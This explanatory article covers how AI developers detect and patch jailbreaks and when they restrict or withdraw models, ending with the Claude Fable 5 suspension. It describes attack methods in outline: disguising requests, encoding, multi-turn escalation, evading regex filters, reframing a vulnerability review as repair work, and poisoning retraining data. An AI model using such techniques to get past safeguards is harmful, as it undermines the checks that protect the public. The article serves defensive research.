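# Responding to a newly discovered AI jailbreak: patching, restricting or withdrawing models

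## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the possible responses

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains output they should block. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to prevent misuse: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring conversations, suspending accounts, and limiting who gets access. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it expects people to find more jailbreaks in its own models.

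Developers learn of jailbreaks in models that people already rely on. They can respond by changing the safeguards while the model keeps running, removing a feature, cutting off a group of users, or switching the model off. Most jailbreaks do not lead to a shutdown, but Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for every user from June 12 to July 1, 2026, after one reported jailbreak led to a US government order.

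### The path of one request

When a user asks a chatbot for working malware, the request first goes through a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. Running a careful classifier on every message would take a lot of computing, so developers put a lighter one in front of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a lightweight probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. Together, the two had 3.5% of the previous generation's computing overhead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's Sol, Terra and Luna models, describes a similar pair. A fast classifier only flags conversations that touch on topics such as biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower "safety reasoner" checks the flagged ones against a list of threats and blocks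 high-risk responses.

A request that passes reaches the model, which its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. On OpenAI's test prompts for severe biological misuse, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided an unsafe answer 94.3% of the time without the other layers. While Sol or Terra writes an answer, activation classifiers monitor the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. If they find any, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until a separate check blocks the answer or lets it resume.

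The remaining layers work after the fact. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for successful and attempted jailbreaks. This requires stored conversations, and The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that the company keeps customer data for 30 days partly for this purpose, which Anthropic said has a real cost with customers. OpenAI may send accounts that cross a risk threshold to automated and sometimes human review, and can then restrict or ban them.

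A jailbreak succeeds when one wording defeats several safeguards at once. OpenAI's monitor caught 94.8% of a deliberately hard set of biology cases. If the model fails on 5.7% of dangerous requests, the monitor misses 5.2%, and the two fail independently, only about 0.3% of requests get past both. The two failure rates come from different test sets, so the result is only illustrative. Attackers try to break that independence, for instance with a request that looks harmless to both the classifier and the model. OpenAI trains the model's refusals for biology separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" them. In cybersecurity, its monitor caught a smaller share of test cases, 80.6%.

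A patch changes the safeguards to block a known attack family while the model stays in service. Developers can retrain a classifier, or widen the set of requests it blocks, without changing the main model. Changing the refusal training requires producing a new version of the model and testing it again. Account enforcement removes people who use the jailbreak, but others can still use it.

### One prompt, its relatives, and what they unlock

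A jailbreak report to a developer may contain only one or two prompts, but these normally rely on an idea that can be worded in many other ways. An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that share one working idea but differ in wording or detail.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models patching mathematically. It covers the set of all possible attacks with "patch regions" $R_1, \ldots, R_m$. Each region is a family of attacks that a single repair can address, and regions may overlap. Let $V_t$ be the attacks that still work at time $t$. Region $i$ is open while $R_i \cap V_t$ is nonempty, and the model assumes that in every round the defender finds a working attack in an open region $i$ with probability at least $\eta_i$. The first find therefore takes at most $1/\eta_i$ rounds on average. A patch that changes the mechanism behind the region ends the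 work on that family, but if each patch blocks only the prompt the defender found, a family with 500 working variants can need 500 separate repairs.

A patch needs to block similar prompts as well as the reported one, and there are reasons to doubt that it will in practice. Classifiers learn from collections of known attacks, and *DoubtProbe* (2026) warns that they can lag behind new prompt patterns or overfit to incidental features of old ones. If the reported prompt stops working, that is therefore only weak evidence that similar prompts will too. After OpenAI worked to mitigate the specific GPT-5.6 jailbreaks reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones.

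Jailbreaks also differ in breadth, which is separate from the size of a jailbreak's family. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Anthropic also has a category of "minor" jailbreaks, which depends on how it sets its classifiers. It sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" that makes it harder for harmful requests to get through. A minor jailbreak unblocks requests within this margin, or sometimes ambiguous requests just beyond it, but not the core harmful behaviours.

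OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity and worries less about narrow ones. It reasons that meaningful help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needs a fresh jailbreak for each exchange must put in rapidly increasing effort for worse results. This seems right for long operations but less convincing when a single answer is enough to do the damage. Anthropic's draft scale of jailbreak severity allows for that case. A narrow or unreliable technique can still earn a higher rating if it yields, say, a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. The higher rating reflects the capability gain, meaning what the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow.

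### Why a patch is not quite a bug fix

The word "patch" comes from software, where a programmer can often find the faulty lines and change them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) says that small code changes often resolve software flaws, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Its example is the adversarial image, a picture altered to fool an image classifier, on which over a decade of research has brought little progress. Yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. These claims are compatible because a developer can usually block the reported technique while the model remains susceptible to similar ones. Even blocking the reported technique can take a long time. Anthropic's draft scale allows for jailbreaks that have no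 near-term mitigation because they exploit some fundamental capability of the model.

It would be easy to overdraw the contrast, since software repairs fail too. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing real programs, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one of them a test confirmed that the repair stopped the original exploit. The attacker then read the repair and got in anyway. (The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not 117 independent trials.)

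The clearer difference from patching software is in the side effects. A classifier has no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining it shifts a learned boundary between similar requests, and some harmless ones end up misclassified as harmful. *PatchBench* (2026) is designed to measure this sort of damage for repairs to a model's internal activations. It collects prompts that drew usable harmful help from a particular model, so that a researcher can patch each failure and look for new faults around the same prompt. It leaves out borderline answers because they make it hard to tell whether a patch worked. This makes the measurement cleaner, but a real patch is likely to do most of its collateral damage on borderline requests.

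Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) recommends "break-fix cycles", in which testers attack the system, developers mitigate the weaknesses found, and the testers attack again.

### Neighbouring deployments

A patch to the attacked model may not protect neighbouring deployments, which are other deployments likely to fall to the same attack. Whether it does depends largely on what they share with the attacked model.

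| What the two share | Example | Does the patch carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's learned parameters) | Copies of Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds | Yes, if the copy runs behind the same updated safeguards |
| Training | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, or an older version of a model | Not reliably; each model needs its own test |
| Safeguards | A topic classifier in use on several OpenAI models | Yes for that layer, once every model has the update |
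| General design only | Another vendor's chatbot | No; the other vendor has to build its own |

Related models may not share the same safeguards, so a patch for one may not protect another. Claude Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, because Anthropic reserved it for a small group of trusted partners. Improving a classifier on Fable 5 therefore does not by itself protect Mythos 5. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model because the models' internal patterns differ, so patching them requires separate work for Sol and Terra.

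Attacks can cross between unrelated models, which makes the last row of the table plausible. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) calls this transferability and gives an example of a prompt built against a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that also worked on OPT-125m, a model several hundred times smaller from a different family. One example doesn't show how often this happens. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), with experiments on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, attributes transfer to similarities in how models represent text internally. If that is the cause, a vendor has little reason to assume its model is safe just because it has received no report.

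### From patch to withdrawal

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave an early systematic list of what a developer can do once a dangerous model is already in use. It drew on incident response in cybersecurity and sorted the options into five classes: restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on kinds of use, and shutdown.

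Developers can respond to a jailbreak at three levels of severity. The mildest response is a patch, which corresponds to O'Brien and colleagues' entries on filtering outputs and on training a dangerous capability away. The next is targeted restriction, in which the developer removes a feature, a kind of use or a group of users while the model stays available to others. It might cap the number of prompts per hour, stop customers from fine-tuning the model, or limit access to an approved list of users. The most severe is withdrawal, which ends all access to the model, temporarily or permanently. O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer may also have to withdraw earlier versions when it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem.

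Patching a model takes the least service away from users, restricting it takes more, and withdrawing it takes the most. The less disruptive responses require the developer to understand more, since a patch requires some knowledge of how the attack works and a withdrawal requires none. A developer can also use more than one response. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes the same measures as a spectrum to combine as needed, and adds that they depend on thresholds and continuous monitoring.

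In one of the 2023 paper's invented scenarios, a company's filters start failing against new attacks that people develop with the help of a competitor's leaked model, and the company cannot patch the holes fast enough. It considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but decides that attackers could break into those accounts and withdraws the model from everyone. Emergency meetings follow on whether other companies' models must be withdrawn too.

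O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that shutting down a model can break the applications that customers have built, and that in some industries the consequences could include loss of life. They pointed out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of launch and Meta withdrew Galactica within three days, before anyone depended on them. They worried that companies would hesitate more once customers relied on a model, and therefore wanted developers to prepare fallbacks in advance. Their scheme also does not extend to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer can no longer restrict access.

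Companies have since built much of this. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic falls back to the older Claude Opus 4.8 for that message. The company also takes jailbreak reports through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. OpenAI has a rapid response team and gives vetted security and biology researchers more permissive settings than the public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Some patching is now partly automated. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system that monitors live traffic for jailbreaks that a small production classifier misses, then updates the classifier. It has completed six rounds of updates so far. But according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers who find a jailbreak still lack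 a safe and reliable way to tell the company.

### Speed, coverage and side effects

The responses can be compared on three measures. The first is speed, the time from the report of a jailbreak to a working mitigation. This excludes the time before the report, when an attacker may have used the technique for weeks. Developers' commitments to act quickly can apply from an even later point. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic undertakes to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity", so its commitment doesn't cover the time taken to confirm severity.

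Coverage is the share of the attack family, and of the affected deployments, that a response reaches. Developers tend to publish a narrower figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that obtain the prohibited output. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This is a strong result for one technique on one model, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks variants or how other models perform without it.

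Side effects include false positives (harmless requests that the safeguards block), lost service and displaced users. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of queries. At that rate, a service with ten million queries a day would refuse 5,000 of them, though some of those refusals would be correct. Withdrawing a model produces no false positives in this sense, but every user loses access, including those who never used the jailbreak. Some of them will move to a competitor, as O'Brien and colleagues expected, whose model may be open to the same attack.

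## Building a patch from a few examples of an attack

A developer who receives one working jailbreak prompt does not have to build the patch from that prompt alone. A language model can write hundreds more that use the same trick, and the developer can train a safety classifier on all of them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Staff reproduce the attack against the live safeguards, confirm that the output is something they should have blocked, and write down how the attack works.
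2. A language model generates variants that keep the attack's method but change the wording or the harmful request.
3. The developer trains a classifier, or configures a simpler filter, on the variants and on harmless prompts.
4. Staff test the filter on attacks that were absent from the training data, including altered ones, and on ordinary traffic.
5. The developer deploys the filter and watches for prompts that still get through.

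Some developers do not wait for a report before starting. OpenAI, for instance, runs an automated search for jailbreaks in its own models.

The harmless prompts in the third step need as much care as the attacks. If every role-play prompt in the training data is an attack, the classifier can learn to block role-play. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a system from the Chinese security company Sangfor, which also writes harmless requests in the style of the attack to prevent this. Sangfor's staff supply a description of the attack and at least 30 examples. Language models work out the rewriting rules that the examples share, then apply them to ordinary requests that Sangfor has already labelled harmful or harmless.

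Sangfor also has a fixed rule for when a patch is good enough. A new version goes live if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new attack and has dropped no more than five points on any earlier one. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a classifier misses attacks or blocks harmless prompts.

### The Rapid Response experiment

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a patch works when the defender has seen very few examples of an attack. It noted that people had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. Because nobody had built a model that resists all jailbreaks, it proposed that developers concentrate on spotting new ones and blocking them quickly.

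Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, contains six attack strategies. In one, a second language model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works. The others hide the request in a harmless-looking task, persuade the model to change its rules, fill a very long prompt with examples of compliance, move gradually towards the forbidden subject over several turns, or encode the request. The researchers also made an altered version of each strategy, for instance by switching to another encoding or adding a second trick. They used 100 harmful requests to produce training examples of the original attacks, a different 100 to test those attacks, and another 100 to test the altered ones.

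The target models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama-Guard-2-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, checked the prompts sent to each model. The defender saw between one and 25 successful examples of each strategy, depending on the run.

To turn these into a training set, Peng and colleagues used a method they call jailbreak proliferation. They showed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model one example and asked it to summarise the strategy, then write a new prompt that applied the strategy to a different harmful request. They made 1,000 such attempts per strategy. Many of the results were faulty. One prompt meant to ask for a weapon instead asked for a household device to give warning signals in an emergency. A classifier trained on such prompts as examples of attacks may start to block harmless requests. Sangfor's system tries to prevent this by checking the label of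 every generated sample and sending bad ones back.

The team compared five ways of using the examples and variants.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regex | A language model writes text patterns (regular expressions) that match the attack prompts, and any match blocks a request | Strong on the same attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Guard fine-tuning | The developer trains Llama Guard further on the attacks, the variants and harmless prompts | Best on both the same and altered attacks |
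| Embedding | A small model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier separates attacks from harmless prompts | Much weaker on altered attacks |
| Guard few-shot | Llama Guard sees the five most similar known attacks next to each new prompt | Loses less on altered attacks than regex or embedding |
| Defence prompt | The system adds a reminder of the model's principles to the user's prompt | Sometimes better on altered attacks, but gains little from more variants |

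With one example of each attack strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same attacks and 93.6% on altered ones, averaged over the target models. Regex also cut the rate on the same attacks more than fifteenfold after one example. Further examples generally lowered the rates on both kinds of attack, though the fine-tuned guard had little room to improve.

The variants account for much of this. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the guard on one example per strategy without any variants, 12% of attacks still succeeded, counting the original and altered attacks together. With the full set of variants, about 1.3% did. The researchers kept the training set the same size by repeating prompts in the runs with few or no variants, so the gap isn't due to the volume of data. Regex and embedding filters also improved, but the attack success rates against them only halved.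 The choice of model to write the variants mattered less. Among models of 8 to 405 billion parameters, switching from the weakest to the strongest lowered the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard by roughly 40%, though the rate didn't fall steadily as the models got stronger.

To measure false positives, the researchers ran each defence on WildChat, a collection of queries people had sent to ChatGPT. All five defences refused more of these queries than the original system, by a margin the researchers considered acceptable, and guard fine-tuning added the fewest refusals. The test probably understates how often guard fine-tuning would refuse harmless queries. The harmless prompts in the training data also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may have improved partly by getting used to that dataset. They had also set the guard's blocking threshold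 to keep the refusal rate where it was before the patch. The creators of the test set had filtered out inappropriate content, so it contains few borderline requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, on which a new filter is most likely to make mistakes.

### Why altered attacks get past some filters

A regular expression matches characters. In the experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a pattern for each attack prompt and revised it until it matched that prompt and none of a set of harmless ones. Patterns written this way tend to rely on details specific to one prompt. An attacker can evade them by misspelling or encoding those details, without changing the idea of the attack.

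The embedding filter is less literal because it compares numerical summaries of the prompts' content. But training only moves the boundary between attacks and harmless prompts. It doesn't change the model that produces the summaries, a small general-purpose model that was not trained to recognise jailbreaks. If altering an attack changes its summary enough, the filter will classify it as harmless.

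Fine-tuning the guard changes the classifier itself. Llama Guard could already recognise many harmful requests in plain language, so it can combine that ability with what it learns about the disguise. This is a plausible explanation for why the fine-tuned guard handled altered attacks better, but Peng and colleagues measured the difference between the methods without isolating its cause.

The researchers designed the altered attacks in this experiment in advance, so the results only show how a patch copes with variations somebody had already thought of, not what happens when a person sees that an attack has stopped working and tries to get around the patch. Anthropic's 99% figure for its new Fable 5 classifier leaves the same question open.

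### Patches against attackers who come back

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, had data on attackers who came back. They studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player protects a virtual bank account by giving instructions to a language model, and other players try to make the model reply "access granted". These attacks are prompt injections, inputs that lead a model to disregard its instructions. They are closely related to jailbreaks, but they target an account owner's instructions rather than a developer's safeguards.

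The game recorded 563,349 attacks between June 2023 and February 2024, including players' tests on their own defences. Attacks on other players succeeded 7.9% of the time. Players could read the full text of every attack on their account and the model's reply, then rewrite their defence.

Chen and colleagues sorted the attack texts into families by how many short character sequences they shared. A research assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study checked 130 pairs from within families and judged that 98% used the same technique. But a single technique can span more than one family. Of 30 pairs that just missed the cutoff for being grouped together, 73% also used the same technique.

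After a breach, further attacks from the same family succeeded 52% of the time until the owner deployed a changed defence, and 22% of the time afterwards. When the owner deployed no change, the rate was 55%. The success rate of the same families against other players barely changed over the same periods, from 25% to 26%, so the drop was not due to the attacks becoming less effective in general.

These rates come from different breaches before and after the change, which could distort the comparison. The researchers therefore also looked at 203 breaches in which the same family had attacked both the target and other players, before and after the change. For these breaches, success against the target fell by 24.5 percentage points more than success against the others (95% interval 13.3 to 36.2).

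The size of the benefit depended on how closely the new attack resembled the old one:

| Which later attacks count as the same | Extra fall in success against the target |
|---|---|
| Only the exact text | 47.4 points |
| Very similar texts | 37.8 points |
| Similar texts (main definition) | 24.5 points |
| Loosely similar texts | 16.5 points |

The rows are based on different sets of breaches and their intervals partly overlap, so the exact differences between them don't mean much. But the overall trend is what you would expect if people mostly fix the weakness they can see. Even the exact text that had broken a defence still worked 36% of the time after the change, down from 86%.

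In 73% of breaches, the owner did not return within a week. When owners did return, they had deployed a change within an hour in 32% of cases, within a day in 62% and within a week in 78%. Over all breaches, only 21% led to a changed defence within a week. Owners rewrote the instructions in 91% of these changes and switched to a different model in 7%.

Many of the same players also used the attack against other accounts. Within a week, players had used 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached them. In 23.2% of the successful hijacks analysed, the attacker had received the text before first using it. When an owner both repaired the defence and reused the attack within a week, the reuse came first in 29% of cases. Repairing one account does not protect the next account that receives the copied text,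 and patching one model may likewise leave neighbouring deployments open. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether a report that describes the technique, without the full attack text, would still let the target repair its defence.

The design can't show that the changes caused the whole improvement. Players chose when to revise their defences and attackers chose whether to return, so the results may count determined attackers many times and omit those who were discouraged from returning. Five popular families of attack also account for 45% of the weight in the comparison of 203 breaches. The game used 2023 models and virtual money, and its defences were instructions that players wrote by hand. A company that retrains a classifier might do better or worse, and would work on a different schedule.

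### Classifiers that retrain as attacks appear

Rapid Response has since moved into production. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems that use it include Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections the company introduced for its more capable models. Other researchers have tried to automate more of the procedure, starting with the discovery of the attack.

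Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, began from a weakness in a version of Llama Guard. It blocked 72% of harmful prompts in plain language, but only 50%, 20% and 12% after the researchers applied three known jailbreak techniques. They built a much smaller classifier that looks for prompts unlike anything in its training data. It represents each prompt $x$ as a vector $f(x)$ and measures the distance to the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt:

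$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^T \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, safe or unsafe, and $\Sigma$ describes how much prompts normally vary in each direction. A deviation counts for more in directions where prompts usually vary little. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the system treats the prompt as new and updates the classifier on it. In the best configuration, the threshold was set so that 99% of the original training prompts fell within it.

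In tests on ten kinds of jailbreak, this method flagged 95.5% of the attacks as unfamiliar. The classifier then reached its best blocking rate after a median of two updates, each on a single prompt. The hardest kind took 38 updates. Llama Guard, updated the same way, needed a median of four.

Two of the tests may overstate how well AdaptiveGuard works in use. All the harmless test prompts were in ordinary language, so a classifier that had learned to block anything oddly formatted would have scored just as well. Sangfor's experience suggests that this is a real danger, since its own classifier wrongly blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play prompts before the company's role-play patch.

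The other problem is that a detector of unusual prompts can miss attacks that look ordinary. When Sangfor's researchers tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats from their own traffic, it flagged 20–60% of the training batch for four of them. It never triggered for the other two, which were new kinds of harmful content in ordinary prose. These results call for some caution because the researchers were comparing a competing method with their own, but the failure follows from how the detector works.

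Sangfor keeps people in the loop at this stage. Staff collect new jailbreaks from customers, internal testing, research papers and security forums, and confirm each threat before the system starts to train. The rest of the round is mostly automatic:

| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and prepare examples | 2 hours |
| Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless samples | 5 hours |
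| The system checks and selects samples | 3 hours |
| The classifier trains on eight H100 graphics processors | 6 hours |
| Extra corrective training, if the result falls short | 8 hours |

A round therefore takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the company's earlier manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the samples are weak in such languages, and staff had to take over. It also handles only single exchanges, so it can't deal with an attack that builds up over a long conversation.

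These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but some of the tests provide stronger evidence. The researchers reproduced three published jailbreak methods that the training pipeline had not used. On these, the original classifier had F1 scores between 71 and 82, and the final version scored between 92 and 97. Each method used a technique that Sangfor had patched, so the improvement is evidence that the patches covered more than the company's own examples.

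Learning from a few examples also seems to work for models that take both images and text. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested two detectors on conversations that start out harmless and become malicious over several turns. The detectors failed without examples of this attack, but improved sharply with five to ten and stayed precise on the original test sets.

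*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that updates collections of known attacks on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly. If a prompt passes the input check but the output check catches the answer, the system stores the prompt as a candidate for the next update, so people don't have to label it. But the system can learn only from attacks that one of its own checks has caught, and a weekly update is slow compared with Sangfor's one-day round.

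### False positives and computing costs

Sangfor's tests show that a patch can remove false positives as well as add them. After the role-play patch, the classifier blocked 1.7% of harmless role-play prompts, down from 66.9%, and caught about as many attacks as before. After a patch against requests for help with gambling, the classifier caught 98.9% of harmful prompts, up from 42.6%, and its false positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%.

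Two patches built from the same examples can differ more than fivefold in how many harmless requests they block, depending on which training samples are kept. Sangfor's system keeps every sample that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones. If the classifier already handles harmful samples better than harmless ones, the system keeps more of the easy harmful samples, and vice versa. When the researchers reversed this rule in the gambling patch, the false positive rate was 8.0% instead of 1.5%. With no easy samples, it was 8.8%.

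These rates come from test sets about the new threat, which Sangfor drew mainly from production traffic, so they don't measure false positives across a whole service. After six patches, the F1 scores of Sangfor's classifier on six general safety benchmarks were between 0.2 points lower and 3 points higher than at the start.

Training a small classifier takes fairly little compute, at 48 processor-hours per round (six hours on eight processors), not counting the generation of samples. But Sangfor retrains from the base model on the data from all earlier rounds so that the new version still detects old attacks, and the training set grows with each patch. To limit this growth, the system keeps only 50–70% of the new samples. Yang and colleagues updated only a small set of added parameters, which takes less compute. In their tests, this also preserved more of the classifier's earlier ability.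 Its F1 score on ordinary prompts was about 85, against 80 when they retrained all of its parameters. Both versions learned to block nearly all the new attacks.

For a large service, the computing power needed to run a classifier on live traffic can matter more than the computing power needed to train it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic's first attempt to fix weaknesses in its older classifiers needed 50% more computing power, before the two-stage design reduced the amount. A developer who adds a separate filter for every new attack could easily increase it instead.

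### Do patches make attacks more expensive?

One objection to patching is that attackers can keep changing an attack until it works again, so the developer never finishes making repairs. Peng and colleagues themselves warn that attackers who learn how a rapid response system works may design attacks around it. The usual reply is that each patch makes the next successful attack harder, which is enough to deter many attackers or slow them down until the developer notices.

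Anthropic's tests offer some support for the reply. Its older system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and attackers found ways to make the prompt and the answer each look harmless on its own. The company replaced the pair with a classifier that checks the answer together with the prompt, then reduced the computation it needed in two steps. At each stage it paid testers to look for jailbreaks that would get the model to answer eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. It counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five.

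| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% |
| Combined classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% |

On these numbers, testers needed about 53,000 queries per vulnerability against the older system and 198,000 against the production version. The second figure is based on a single discovery, so chance alone could account for the difference. A standard 95% interval around one event runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 events, and the upper end would give the production version a worse rate than the older system. Pooling the three newer systems gives somewhat better evidence of an improvement, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate. The payments, test questions and protected models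 also changed between rounds.

Testers also took longer to break the combined classifier than the older system. They spent an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks they found in the older system, and 100 hours on the only one they found in the combined classifier. The paid testers found none in the two-stage version, but experts outside the bounty programme succeeded with substantial effort and automated tools.

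Evading a classifier may also make the answers attackers get worse. Two jailbreaks that disguised their requests and answers to evade the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. If a patch forces attackers into clumsier disguises, the help they get is less useful. But because some disguises lower the score less than others, attackers can look for one that does less harm to the answers.

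Most of this evidence, however, concerns redesigned classifiers, which are a bigger change than a quick patch built from a few examples. The Tensor Trust figures are probably a better guide to such patches. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about two attempts on average to break in at a success rate of 52%, and between four and five at 22%. That increase would hardly deter an attacker who can try again for free.

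An attacker can also avoid the extra work by switching to a different technique. Sangfor's records allow a rough check of how well this works, because the company tested each version of its classifier on threats it had not yet patched. On a jailbreak technique that uses mathematical notation, the original classifier had an F1 score of 58. The score was 69 after five patches against other threats, and 97 after a patch against the technique itself. The earlier patches helped a little, but they left the classifier far weaker against this technique than against the attacks it had already learned. Patching seems to make variations on a known attack much harder, but a different attack only slightly harder.

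How much that matters depends on how scarce new ideas are and on how much harm an attacker can do before the next patch. Peng and colleagues, too, expect rapid response to work better against long operations than against misuse that needs only one answer. They add that the developer has more time to notice a jailbreak if people try it on minor requests before using it for anything dangerous.

Huang and colleagues showed that attackers can also corrupt the training data of a rapid response system, so that the updated classifier blocks harmless requests or lets certain jailbreaks through. Sangfor cites this risk as a reason to have staff confirm every new threat before training begins, even though the check takes about two hours each time.

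## Claude Fable 5: withdrawn for everyone, then patched

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and had shut it off for all users by Friday night. It did so because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. The company had not wanted to withdraw Fable 5, because it considered the jailbreak behind the shutdown minor and had found that other public models could do the same things.

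### What the safeguards were meant to stop

The partners who got Mythos 5 were members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected companies and infrastructure providers access for defensive work. Everyone else got Fable 5. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Users see a notice whenever a request falls back to Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data.

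Cybersecurity is the hardest of these subjects to police because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. After the model returned, Anthropic published the four categories of request that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), testing a network by breaking in, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
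| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some low-risk and benign requests as a safety margin. If they blocked only harmful requests, any small misjudgement would let a harmful one through. With the margin, a trick that makes requests look slightly safer than they are will mostly let through harmless ones.

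Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and users noticed. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that security workers complained on launch day that they couldn't get the model to do basic defensive tasks.

Before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards and paid outsiders to attack them. Testers in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Another outside partner sent the model harmful requests about cyberattacks, some of them disguised with one of 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. The partner's tests used single requests with a harmful purpose, whereas the technique that led to the shutdown used requests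 that a programmer might routinely make.

The first public claim of a jailbreak came from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that he said he had "liberated" the model shortly after launch, and that he posted screenshots on several sensitive subjects. Anthropic replied that he had only coaxed the model past its own refusals and had not defeated the separate classifiers. It added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information already in public sources. Pliny's claim is separate from the Amazon report, though CyberScoop wrote that reports from Amazon and another researcher, whom it did not name, had alarmed the administration.

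### One day from the phone calls to the shutdown

Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells access to Claude models through its cloud service. Its researchers gave Claude models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their paper, described the work in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic, by contrast, said the model had identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, had written code that demonstrated how to exploit one.

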